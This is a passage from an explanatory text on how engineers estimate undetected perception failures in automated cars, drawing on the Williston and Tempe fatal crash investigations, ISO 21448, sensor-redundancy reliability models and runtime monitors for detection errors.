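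Suppose one car encounters 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles, the engineers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all.

The other car has 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. The engineers have again seen about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all were different, so they have seen only 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

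A distribution is heavy-tailed if rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argued that a heavy tail of surprises could defeat any simple process of driving, failing and fixing. He did not claim to have shown that surprises on real roads follow such a distribution, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide.

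The two cars have the same failure rate, so counting failures per mile can't tell them apart. What differs is how often failures repeat. The statistician I. J. Good published a way of using this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ events seen

To see why it works, let pᵢ be the probability that an event is of kind i. The probability that kind i appears exactly once among N events is N × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once. Dividing by N gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the probability that the Nth event is of a kind absent from the N − 1 events before it.

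Suppose reviewers have found 200 perception failures in a fleet's logs and sorted them into 60 kinds, 30 of which they have seen only once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 30/200, or 15%. If reviewers find one failure per 10,000 miles, and engineers perfectly fix all 60 known kinds, failures of unknown kinds will still turn up about once every 67,000 miles. For Koopman's cars, the estimated chance is close to zero with 100 kinds of failure and about 99% with 100,000, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

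The estimate depends heavily on how people sort the failures. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, among reflections of red lights, is an edge case. If a system failed to detect that child, a reviewer could file the failure under "children", "rain" or "red reflections", or give it a category of its own. The estimate is 100% when the categories are so narrow that every failure is unique, and it falls towards zero when they are very broad. The calculation also assumes that future failures come from the same mix as past ones, but a new city or a software update can change that mix.

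Silent failures pose a more basic problem, because the 200 failures include only those that reviewers found. A kind of failure that nobody has noticed adds nothing to either number in the fraction, so the 15% is the chance that the next *discovered* failure is new. Two fatal crashes revealed kinds of failure that had gone unnoticed.

### Williston, May 2016: no truck in the data

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida. Its Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, and the driver was supposed to supervise it. A truck coming the other way turned left across the road. The car passed under the semitrailer, which tore off its roof, and the driver died. Neither the driver nor the car had braked.

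Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained 42 hours of data from the car. They needed Tesla's help because only the company had software that could read the files. The data included the car's speed, its steering angle and the distance to any vehicle ahead. Autopilot detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip but detected none in the final 95 seconds. The NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but neither activated. The camera images that investigators recovered came from an unrelated earlier event.

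The log therefore looked like that of a car on an empty road until the impact triggered fault codes. Investigators knew there had been a truck from the wreckage and a witness.

On the same trip, the car had displayed seven messages telling the driver to hold the steering wheel and followed six of them with a chime. These warnings came from a system that measured the force of his hands on the wheel. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, the system detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. This alarm for driver inattention worked as designed, but the car had no alarm for when its own detector missed something.

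The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated whether the cars had a defect. Its *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) describes an emergency braking system that acted only if camera and radar agreed. The camera software was trained to recognise vehicles using a large set of images of their rear ends, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road met neither criterion. The criteria were this narrow partly to prevent the car from braking for things that weren't there.

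NHTSA found no defect and no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. None of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed had designed emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic in models up to 2016. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. The car had therefore failed to respond to a truck in daylight and clear weather with every component in working order. In March 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot struck another semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the Tesla's driver also died, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

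### Tempe, March 2018: a pedestrian under other names

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, left a far better record. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car carried lidar, radar and cameras, and Uber gave investigators a playback of the sensor data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact.

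| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
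| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; one-second pause begins, with no alert |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
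| 0.02 | 39 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn ahead. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

This was a different kind of error from the one in Williston. The software misjudged what the object was and where it was going. It had detected an object in roughly the right place for more than five seconds, so this was not a miss by the definition used for the woman between the vans.

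NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how one error led to the other. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its type. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was normally to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the type changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so each change discarded the evidence that the woman was steadily crossing the road. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no preset goal either. The software could have predicted her crossing from her speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

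The car was about 22 metres away when the software finally determined that she was in its path. Stopping from 43 mph at the hardest braking Uber allowed, 7 metres per second squared, takes about 27 metres, and more if the braking has to build up gradually. For such emergencies, Uber had programmed a one-second pause during which the car would not brake and the software would check the hazard again, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If a collision was still unavoidable after the pause, the car would sound an alert and slow gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

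Whether the Tempe crash was a silent failure depends on how strictly one reads the log. The system reported no sensor or system fault during the trip, and its alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. Because the alarm sounded and the operator took over, the crash would still count as both a caught failure and a disengagement in a simple tally.

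Uber relied on the operator to notice what the software missed. In-car video shows her looking down towards the centre console for five of the last six seconds, and streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip. NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. A stretch of log with no interventions by the test driver may therefore reflect an inattentive driver rather than software that made no errors.

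### What the Tempe log held before anyone looked

Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, 50,000 runs without hitting a pedestrian show only that the chance of hitting one is below about 1 in 17,000 per run. The software had probably changed an object's label and discarded its history on many earlier runs, but this would have had no visible effect unless the object was moving into the car's path. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode across its test fleet. None involved the Uber car hitting a pedestrian, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car.

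The data still contained a warning sign, because a classification that changes from vehicle to unknown to bicycle within a few seconds is suspicious even to someone who doesn't know what the object is. The car recorded each change, but its software had no rule that treated repeated changes as a fault. Investigators could find the sequence after the crash because they knew which object to look at and when.

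Two simulations suggest that the crash was avoidable. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems used the same radar frequencies and could send conflicting commands to the brakes. Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking on, using 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, but Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

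Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, and no longer had the one-second pause. The rerun shows that engineers could fix a known failure. It is a poor estimate of how often the new software would fail, because this was the one case everybody at Uber had studied.

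Uber also told NTSB that removing the pause had not caused more false emergency braking. Uber was then testing its cars at no more than 25 mph, so the finding may not apply at the speed of the crash.

### ISO 21448 and the unknown unsafe scenario

Safety standards for vehicle electronics had concentrated on faults. ISO 26262, the source of the severity classes that Waymo used, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken wire or a software crash. It offers little guidance on hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when the camera works properly but the system has not learned to recognize the side of a trailer.

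The International Organization for Standardization addressed that gap with ISO 21448, which deals with the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It came out as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. The standard covers hazards that arise because a system's specification or performance falls short, even though no component has failed. It also covers misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

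The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing that the system copes | Improve the system, or restrict where and how people use it |
| Unknown | No action needed, though testing may turn some up | Search for them, so that they become known |

A developer tries to shrink both unsafe groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can write repeatable tests for the known scenarios, but they have to search for the unknown ones by driving varied routes, analysing how sensors fail and simulating combinations of conditions that nobody has encountered. The standard leaves developers to set and justify a target for the remaining risk, so they again have to estimate the rate of events nobody has seen.

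It is not always obvious which category a scenario belongs to. The truck crossing in Williston was a known unsafe scenario for the industry. A government-sponsored project had reported in 2011 that emergency braking could not reliably respond to crossing vehicles. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, only on limited-access highways, but Tesla did not prevent them from using it elsewhere. In Tempe, Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It may not have known that a woman pushing a bicycle would make the system's labels alternate, and that each change of label would discard the record of her movement. The scenario was known if described as "pedestrian crosses mid-block", but probably not if described in enough detail to predict the crash.

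In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that industry safety standards still emphasise reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and rely on assumptions from when a human supervised the car. They argue that removing the driver greatly widens what a developer must consider, because the car then operates in an open world. Tesla and Uber had both relied on a supervising human to handle hazards outside their designs.

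## From 2017: estimating missed objects by comparing sensors

An automated car usually carries several sensors that cover the same stretch of road, so engineers can check one against another even when nobody is supervising the car. If a pedestrian appears on the lidar's object list but not on the camera's, at least one list is wrong, and engineers can find the disagreement in the log without waiting for a crash or a takeover. Some systems also use such disagreements to raise an alarm in real time. It is harder to estimate how many objects are missing from every list.

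From 2017, Mario Berk, Daniel Straub and colleagues at the carmaker Audi and the Technical University of Munich studied whether a company could learn its sensors' error rates from ordinary fleet data, without a reference. Audi funded the project, according to *Reliability assessment of environment perception sensors*, a web page of the university's risk analysis group (ERA Group). Yazidi, Oommen and Goodwin had already looked for a way to separate good sensors from bad ones without ground truth in *On Distinguishing between Reliable and Unreliable Sensors* (2015).

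### Two lists and an empty corner

Suppose a camera and a lidar watch the same road, and neither reports an object that isn't there. The camera reports 950 objects, the lidar reports 940, and 900 are on both lists.

| | On the lidar's list | Not on the lidar's list |
|---|---|---|
| On the camera's list | 900 | 50 |
| Not on the camera's list | 40 | ? |

The two lists together contain 990 different objects. To fill the empty corner, assume that the sensors' misses are independent, so the camera is as likely to find an object that the lidar missed as one that it found. The camera found 900 of the lidar's 940 objects, or 95.7%. If its 950 objects are also 95.7% of everything on the road, then

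total ≈ 950 × 940 / 900 ≈ 992

and both sensors missed about 2. Ecologists count fish in the same way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

If glare from a low sun hides 10 more objects from both sensors, neither list includes them, so the counts are still 950, 940 and 900. The estimate of missed objects is still 2, but the true number is 12. This is a common-cause error, because one weakness makes both sensors fail together.

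The formula can allow for this with one more term:

missed by both = θ × (50 × 40) / 900

Here θ is 1 if the misses are independent and larger if they tend to coincide. In the example with glare it is 5.4. But the table gives only three counts, and we now have four unknowns: the total, the two detection rates and θ. Recording more data doesn't help. With a hundred times as many objects, the formula gives 222 joint misses if θ is 1 and 1,200 if θ is 5.4, and both answers fit the lists perfectly.

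Ignoring the glare affects the estimates for each sensor alone much less. An engineer who ignored it would conclude that the camera misses 4.3% of objects, when it misses 5.2%. The estimate of objects that every sensor missed would be wrong by more than a factor of five. The comparison therefore works fairly well for grading individual sensors but poorly for counting the objects they all missed, which are the ones most likely to cause a silent failure.

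Engineers can correct for some shared causes of misses by splitting the data by condition. Suppose 500 objects appear at noon, when each sensor misses 1%, and another 500 appear in fog, when each misses 20%. If the misses are independent within each condition, about 20 objects escape both sensors, nearly all of them in fog. The formula gives only 9 for the pooled lists, because both sensors miss more objects in fog and their misses are therefore correlated. Applied to the fog data alone, it gives the correct 20.

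This works if the log records the fog, but some causes of error are too brief or too local for the log to capture. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) separates the weather, which changes a sensor's error rate over minutes or hours, from effects that last a few seconds, such as a gust of rain, an object that reflects poorly, or a low sun that blinds optical sensors. The brief effects also make errors persist from one measurement to the next. If a sensor measures 20 times a second and misses an object for five seconds, the 100 missed measurements are closer to a single event than to 100 separate ones.

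### Treating what was really there as a hidden variable

In practice, object lists also contain ghosts, which are reports of objects that don't exist. An object on only one list may therefore be a real object that the other sensor missed, or a ghost. If 20 of the camera's 50 unmatched objects and 10 of the lidar's 40 are ghosts, removing them lowers the estimated number of objects missed by both sensors from 2.2 to 1.

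A German conference paper by Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, outlines a model that estimates misses and ghosts together. It works as follows:

1. Pick a limited area near the car and ask, at each moment, only whether it contains at least one object. The true answer is a hidden variable, equal to 1 or 0, and p is the average probability that it is 1.
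2. Give each sensor two unknown rates: the probability that it reports an object when there is one, and the probability that it reports one when there is none.
3. Add parameters for how strongly the errors of different sensors depend on each other.
4. Record which sensors reported something. With n sensors there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, so three sensors give eight.
5. Find the values of all the unknowns that best account for how often each pattern occurs.

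The calculation behind the last step adds up the two ways in which a pattern can arise:

P(pattern) = p × P(pattern, if there is an object) + (1 − p) × P(pattern, if there is none)

The method is Bayesian. It starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and gives more weight to those that make the observed patterns likely, so it produces a range for each error rate.

Such a model uses the other sensors as an imperfect reference for each one in turn. As an invented example, suppose an area is occupied 30% of the time, and three sensors each detect 95% of objects and falsely report one 1% of the time when the area is empty, with independent errors. If two sensors report an object and the third doesn't, the probability that an object is there is 99.5%. If only one reports an object, the probability is about 9%. If none does, it is about 1 in 18,000.

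If glare hides 1% of all objects from all three sensors, an object is present in about 1 in 225 of the moments that look empty, some 80 times as many as without glare. Yet the detection patterns would occur almost exactly as often as on a road with no glare that was occupied 29.7% of the time instead of 30%. Nobody knows the true occupancy to within 0.3 percentage points, so the model would estimate 29.7% and leave out the objects hidden by glare.

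Berk and colleagues also convert the probabilities into a rate per hour, which is what a safety target needs:

misses per hour = (1 − probability of detection) × p / Δt

Δt is the length of one time step, in hours. It is chosen to match how long an error must last before it matters, since driving software normally waits for several consistent measurements before acting. If the combined sensors miss an object in one of every million occupied half-second steps, and the area is occupied 30% of the time, they miss one about every 460 hours.

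### What a third sensor adds

Whether the unknowns can be worked out depends first on how many there are. The frequencies of the 2ⁿ patterns from n sensors must add up to 1, so they give 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers.

| Sensors | Separate numbers in the data | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns with a dependence term for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
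| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

The last column has separate terms for misses and for ghosts. If ghosts are possible, two sensors are not enough, even if their errors are independent. The calculation with 992 objects worked only because it excluded ghosts. Three sensors are just enough if their errors are independent, and five are needed to allow for dependence between every pair. Having enough numbers is necessary but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. For instance, the data fit equally well if "object" and "no object" are swapped throughout, so the model needs the added assumption that the sensors are right more often than wrong.

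A third sensor can expose a weakness that the other two share. Suppose a radar reports 900 objects, and each of two cameras misses 45 of them. If the cameras' misses were independent, the cameras would miss about 2 objects in common. If they miss 11 in common, they probably share a weakness, such as glare, that doesn't affect the radar.

That inference is uncertain, because the nine extra reports could also be radar ghosts, which both cameras correctly left out. The model has to divide the reports between the two explanations using its assumptions about how often each occurs. The data also can't reveal a weakness shared by all the sensors, however many the car has, because such a weakness only adds to the moments when none of them reports anything.

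### Tests against known answers

In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) first tested the idea on synthetic data, for which they had chosen the true error rates. The method recovered those rates if it used an adequate model of the sensors' errors and of the dependence between them. They name checking that model without a reference as the main challenge. The result supports the mathematics but provides no evidence about real sensors, whose errors may depend on each other in ways that nobody has modelled. *Exploiting Redundancy for Reliability Analysis of Sensor Perception in Automated Driving Vehicles* is a related paper by Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2020).

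Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) ran the first test on real recordings in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*. They chose an area that five sensors all covered, matched the objects across the sensors' lists, and estimated each sensor's reliability from the lists alone. They then compared the estimates with a reference made from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates were of the same order of magnitude as the reference but did not match it exactly.

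That is good enough for an engineer choosing between a sensor that misses 1 object in 20 and one that misses 1 in 1,000. But the errors multiply when estimating how often two sensors miss the same object. If the estimated miss rate is three times too low for each sensor, the estimate for both together is nine times too low, even before accounting for causes that make both fail at once. And the comparison concerned the reliability of individual sensors, which the glare example suggests is easier to estimate than the rate of joint misses.

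In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with object data derived from a published Waymo dataset. They added a step that turns each object list into a map of the surroundings, in which an object is either present or absent. Their estimates of the sensors' reliability were close, but the results were not robust across different sets of parameters.

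This limitation is serious because a company that uses the method for lack of a reference can't see which settings give the right answer, as a researcher with a reference can. The company would have several different error rates and no way to choose between them.

The settings can affect this estimate because two sensors rarely place an object in exactly the same spot, and one setting determines how far apart two reports can be and still count as one object. In the example with 950 and 940 objects, suppose the software fails to match 20 of the 900 shared objects because their reported positions differ slightly. The lists then seem to share only 880, and the estimate of joint misses rises from 2.2 to 4.8, although neither sensor has missed anything more. A looser rule lowers the estimate, because it can merge a pedestrian whom only the lidar detected with a cyclist whom only the camera detected,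 which hides one miss by each sensor.

### What independent sensors would save

Dependence between sensors also matters to engineers who do have labels, because it determines how much they have to test. Berk and colleagues (2018) consider a hypothetical target of one fatal failure per billion hours. Testing the whole car against it would take about 2 billion hours without a failure. They call this problem the "approval trap"; Kalra and Paddock had earlier described a version of it in miles. To avoid it, Berk and colleagues propose testing each sensor separately and calculating how the sensors would perform together.

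Suppose the car accepts an object if at least two of three sensors report it. It then misses the object only if two sensors miss it together. If each sensor errs with a small probability q in a half-second step, independently of the others, the probability that at least two err is about 3q². There are 7,200 such steps in an hour, so the target works out at 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ per step:

3q² = 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, so q ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

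That allows each sensor about 1.5 errors per thousand hours. A company could check this in roughly 1,000 hours of driving, or a few weeks with a handful of cars.

The saving shrinks quickly if errors coincide. Berk and colleagues showed in 2017 that, for rare errors, the correlation between two sensors' errors is roughly the probability that one sensor errs given that the other has. By the formulas in the 2018 paper, a correlation of only 0.01 would limit each sensor to about one error in 30 million hours. If the errors were completely dependent, each sensor alone would have to meet the original target of a billion hours, and having three would bring no benefit.

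The arrangement also needs three working sensors. A camera may perform poorly throughout the night, and dirt can disable a lidar for a whole trip. Berk and colleagues suggest either restricting when the car may drive itself or calculating separately for the share of time when only two sensors are useful.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), at the University of Wuppertal, calculated the same trade-off in numbers of labelled images in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. Their best case assumes that human drivers in Germany drive 250 million kilometres per fatal accident, that the car should be ten times safer, and that perception may account for half of the permitted risk. It also assumes that one image every 10 metres is enough and that labelling each image takes five minutes at the 2019 minimum wage, or about €0.78. They count a failure only if all the perception systems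 are wrong at once. The costs below the first row are their price per image multiplied by their numbers of images.

| Perception systems | Images to label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One, tested directly | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
| Two, independent errors | 52 million | €40 million |
| Three, independent errors | 1.5 million | €1.2 million |
| Two, correlation 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |
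| Three, correlations 0.01 | 5 billion | €3.9 billion |

The first figure is about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. With three independent systems, the test would cost as much as a modest research project, but a correlation of 0.01 would make it about 3,000 times as expensive.

The reason is visible in the formula for two systems that each fail with probability q and whose failures have correlation ρ:

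P(both fail) ≈ ρq + q²

If q is one in a million, q² is one in a trillion. With ρ = 0.01, the first term is one in 100 million, which is 10,000 times larger than q², so it accounts for almost all of the result. Independence is a good approximation only if ρ is about as small as q.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much data a company would need to show that ρ is small enough. The uncertainty in a measured correlation near zero is about 1/√N for N images, so showing that ρ is no larger than q takes at least a few times 1/q² images. But q² is the failure rate the two systems were meant to achieve together, and testing for that rate directly also takes a few times 1/q² images. Using data to prove that the systems are independent therefore takes about as many images as the test that independence was supposed to replace. An engineer who wants to test with fewer images has to justify independence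 some other way, such as with an argument from physics.

### Networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how often neural networks err together. They trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to recognise small colour photographs of animals and machines. When both networks had the same training data, their errors had a correlation of about 0.71 on letters and 0.74 on photographs. Giving them different structures or different random starting values hardly changed the correlation. Training them on separate halves of the data reduced it to about 0.58 on letters and 0.65 on photographs.

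In the most varied pairs, each network got about 10.4% of the letters wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of the letters. At a correlation of 0.58, both are wrong on about 6.5%, six times as many.

The researchers then sorted the images by how uncertain the networks were. Among the images on which the networks were most confident, the correlation was close to 1, so if one network was wrong, the other nearly always was too. It fell to about 0.25 among the images with the greatest uncertainty. This makes it harder to find silent failures by comparing networks, because confident errors are the least likely to trigger a warning. Some of the shared errors may be labelling mistakes, though. If a person labelled a letter wrongly, two networks that identify it correctly will both be counted as wrong.

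To make the networks' errors less correlated, the researchers added a training penalty that discouraged each network from repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A strong penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

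Different views of an object helped more. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a rough imitation of different sensors. Without any special training, the average correlation was about 0.24. This was much lower than for networks with identical images, but still about 24 times the 0.01 that had already eliminated most of the saving in data. Gottschalk and colleagues concluded that correlations like these would reduce the required data by at most a factor of ten.

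These were small networks on simple tasks, and five views of one digit are much more alike than a camera image and a radar echo. The researchers acknowledge that the findings don't carry over directly to real sensors. But networks that differed in structure and training data were still far from independent, which shifts the burden of proof to those who assume independence.

### Fleet scale and shared blind spots

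The main argument for comparing sensors is scale. Customers' cars already carry cameras and radar, and some carry lidar. Berk and colleagues (2019) point out that a manufacturer could therefore collect data from cars that people drive themselves, using standard sensors and no reference equipment. These cars would meet far more kinds of weather, road and traffic than any test fleet, and nobody would have to label images. The manufacturer could do this before letting any of those cars drive themselves. Even a biased estimate could help detect changes. If a camera's estimated miss rate doubles after a software update, and the other sensors haven't changed, something has probably gone wrong with the camera.

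Common-cause error is an objection to this, and the most common reply is that radar, cameras and lidar work on different physical principles. Berk and colleagues (2018) expect the sensors' errors to be only weakly dependent for this reason. That is plausible for many causes of error. Darkness, for example, hampers a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. However, they also list dependence between sensor technologies as a question for future research, and because even a very small correlation matters, weak dependence may still be too much.

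Different sensors can miss the same object for reasons unrelated to how they work. The woman in the dark coat was standing between two parked vans, and while the vans blocked the view, no camera, lidar or radar on the car could detect her. Design choices can have the same effect. The camera and radar in the Tesla that crashed near Williston worked on different physical principles, but neither was designed to detect a trailer crossing the road.

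Another reply is to model the dependence explicitly, as Berk's group did. This is better than assuming independence, and with several sensors engineers can estimate some of the dependence between pairs from the data. But the form of the model remains an assumption. The model that Berk and colleagues use to set requirements for sensors has a single correlation for all pairs, and they warn that it can't represent certain extreme kinds of dependence. A cause that occurs on very few days but blinds every sensor at once could produce dependence of that kind. Where the data contain no information about a parameter, a Bayesian estimate returns the range the engineer put in. If she believes that θ in the two-sensor formula lies between 1 and 10, the estimate of joint misses will run from 2 to 22 per thousand or so objects, no matter how many cars contribute data.

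A small labelled sample can narrow that range. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest something similar when a stronger network supplies provisional labels, which is to compare its disagreements with the tested network against real errors on a moderate number of human-labelled images. In the glare example, suppose engineers label a random stretch of recording that contains about 1,000 objects and find 12 that neither sensor reported. The independence formula predicted 2, so the sample shows that the sensors' misses have a common cause. Twelve events give a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 21, and the engineers could apply the corrected value of θ to the rest of the fleet's data, as long as the sample came from the same mix of conditions.

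The same check fails for rare causes. If something hides one object in 100,000 from every sensor, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no example. By the rule of three, showing that joint misses are rarer than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 labelled objects with no joint misses among them. The labellers would also need a better view than the sensors had, because someone looking for a pedestrian in an image full of glare is likely to miss her too.

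## From 2017: monitors that try to raise the missing alarm

Engineers who compare sensor lists after a drive can find a pedestrian the car missed, but too late to help that person. A runtime monitor makes similar checks while the car is moving. It runs beside the perception software, looks for signs that an output is wrong, and raises an alarm when it finds them. If the alarm comes in time, the error is no longer a silent failure, and the car can slow down, stop or hand over to a driver.

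The monitor has no ground truth either, so it relies on indirect signs, such as an object that vanishes or two modules that disagree. Its coverage, or recall, is the share of real failures it flags, and its precision is the share of its alarms that correspond to a real failure. Precision is much easier to measure, because reviewers only have to check what the monitor flagged.

### Cars that vanish between frames

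Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, built a monitor for cars that a camera-based detector has missed. It works in three steps:

1. A tracking program follows each detected car from one image to the next by its appearance. If the tracker still places a car where the detector now reports nothing, that spot becomes a candidate miss.
2. Two cameras mounted side by side record nearly the same scene. Software works out how far each part of the scene shifts between the two images, moves the right camera's detections to where they should appear in the left image, and adds any without a counterpart to the candidates.
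3. A classifier decides which candidates are real misses, using their size, position and overlap with other detections. This step is necessary because trackers drift, and because a car that the right camera can see may be hidden from the left one.

The researchers trained the monitor on scenes from a video game, whose engine supplies the true position of every car. They tested it on KITTI, a public collection of labelled street recordings. With the best of three detectors, the check over time scored an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, and the check between cameras scored 0.88. Treating every candidate as a miss, with no classifier, scored 0.87 for the check over time and 0.81 for the check between cameras.

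These scores measure only how well the candidates were sorted. If the detector misses a car in every frame from both cameras, the car never becomes a candidate, so it can't lower the scores. Another result gives a rough idea of how many of the detector's misses the monitor finds. Adding the misses it found to the detector's output raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 83.95% to 87.52%. If every reported car was real, the detector had missed about 28% of the cars, and the monitor recovered about a fifth of those. The recovered share would be somewhat higher if some of the reported cars were ghosts. The two checks flagged 1,335 and 1,509 misses but had only 493 in common, which is a good reason to run both but also suggests that many misses escaped both.

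Even with low coverage, the monitor can show where a detector misses more objects. On recordings from Oxford, several junctions had about twice as many suspected misses per image as others that looked similar. If the monitor catches about the same share of misses everywhere, engineers could send test cars to those junctions without knowing the true miss rate at any of them.

Hu (2020), writing at General Motors, notes in *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* that these checks may not catch an object missing from consecutive frames or from both cameras at once. A frozen camera image would also pass, because the object list would not change between frames. Hu therefore measures how much the image data change from frame to frame and treats no change as a fault. Hu also detects blank images, which have zero variation across the picture. These tests are simple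 and useful, but they detect broken data, so they would not have caught the failure to detect the woman in the dark coat, when the camera was working. For misses like that one, Hu compares the detections with an outside reference, such as reports from other vehicles, and assumes that the reference is correct.

### Rules that outputs must obey

Engineers often know what an impossible output looks like even when they don't know the correct one. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) encodes this knowledge in functions that check a model's inputs and outputs. A function returns zero if it finds nothing wrong and a higher number for a more serious problem. Each function took at most 60 lines of code.

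To measure precision, the researchers drew 50 random examples that each rule had flagged and checked them by hand.

| Rule | What triggers it | Flagged examples with a real model error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A vehicle disappears from a video and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | A vehicle shows up only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle detections overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera detections don't match | 98% |

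With only 50 examples, even a perfect result is compatible with about 6% of alarms being false. The researchers also could not use the flicker rule on their driving dataset because it had only two samples per second.

Some of the errors they found had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all detections. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence detections would have missed them.

A rule that flags labels switching back and forth might have helped in Tempe by raising an alarm 4.2 seconds before impact, when Uber's software labelled the woman a vehicle for the second time. The car was then about 84 metres away and needed roughly a third of that distance to stop. The rule would have worked only if the software had recognised that the changing labels belonged to one object. Nobody has published how often it would have raised an alarm on Uber's uneventful drives, and the company was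 already worried about unnecessary braking.

Kang and colleagues reported the precision of their rules but not their coverage. They also used the flagged examples to retrain the models. On a night-time street video, this raised the detector's accuracy score from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100 without any new human labels. But retraining makes later alarm counts harder to interpret, because a detector stops flickering whether it finds a car in every frame or misses it in every frame. The researchers could tell the difference because they had labelled test data, but a company that only counts alarms would see the same drop in alarms in both cases.

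### Working out which module is wrong

Comparing the camera's list with the lidar's can reveal an error, but not which sensor made it. Antonante and colleagues combined many such comparisons in a diagnostic graph, which links each comparison to the failures it could reveal. They tried it on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a simulator that supplied the ground truth.

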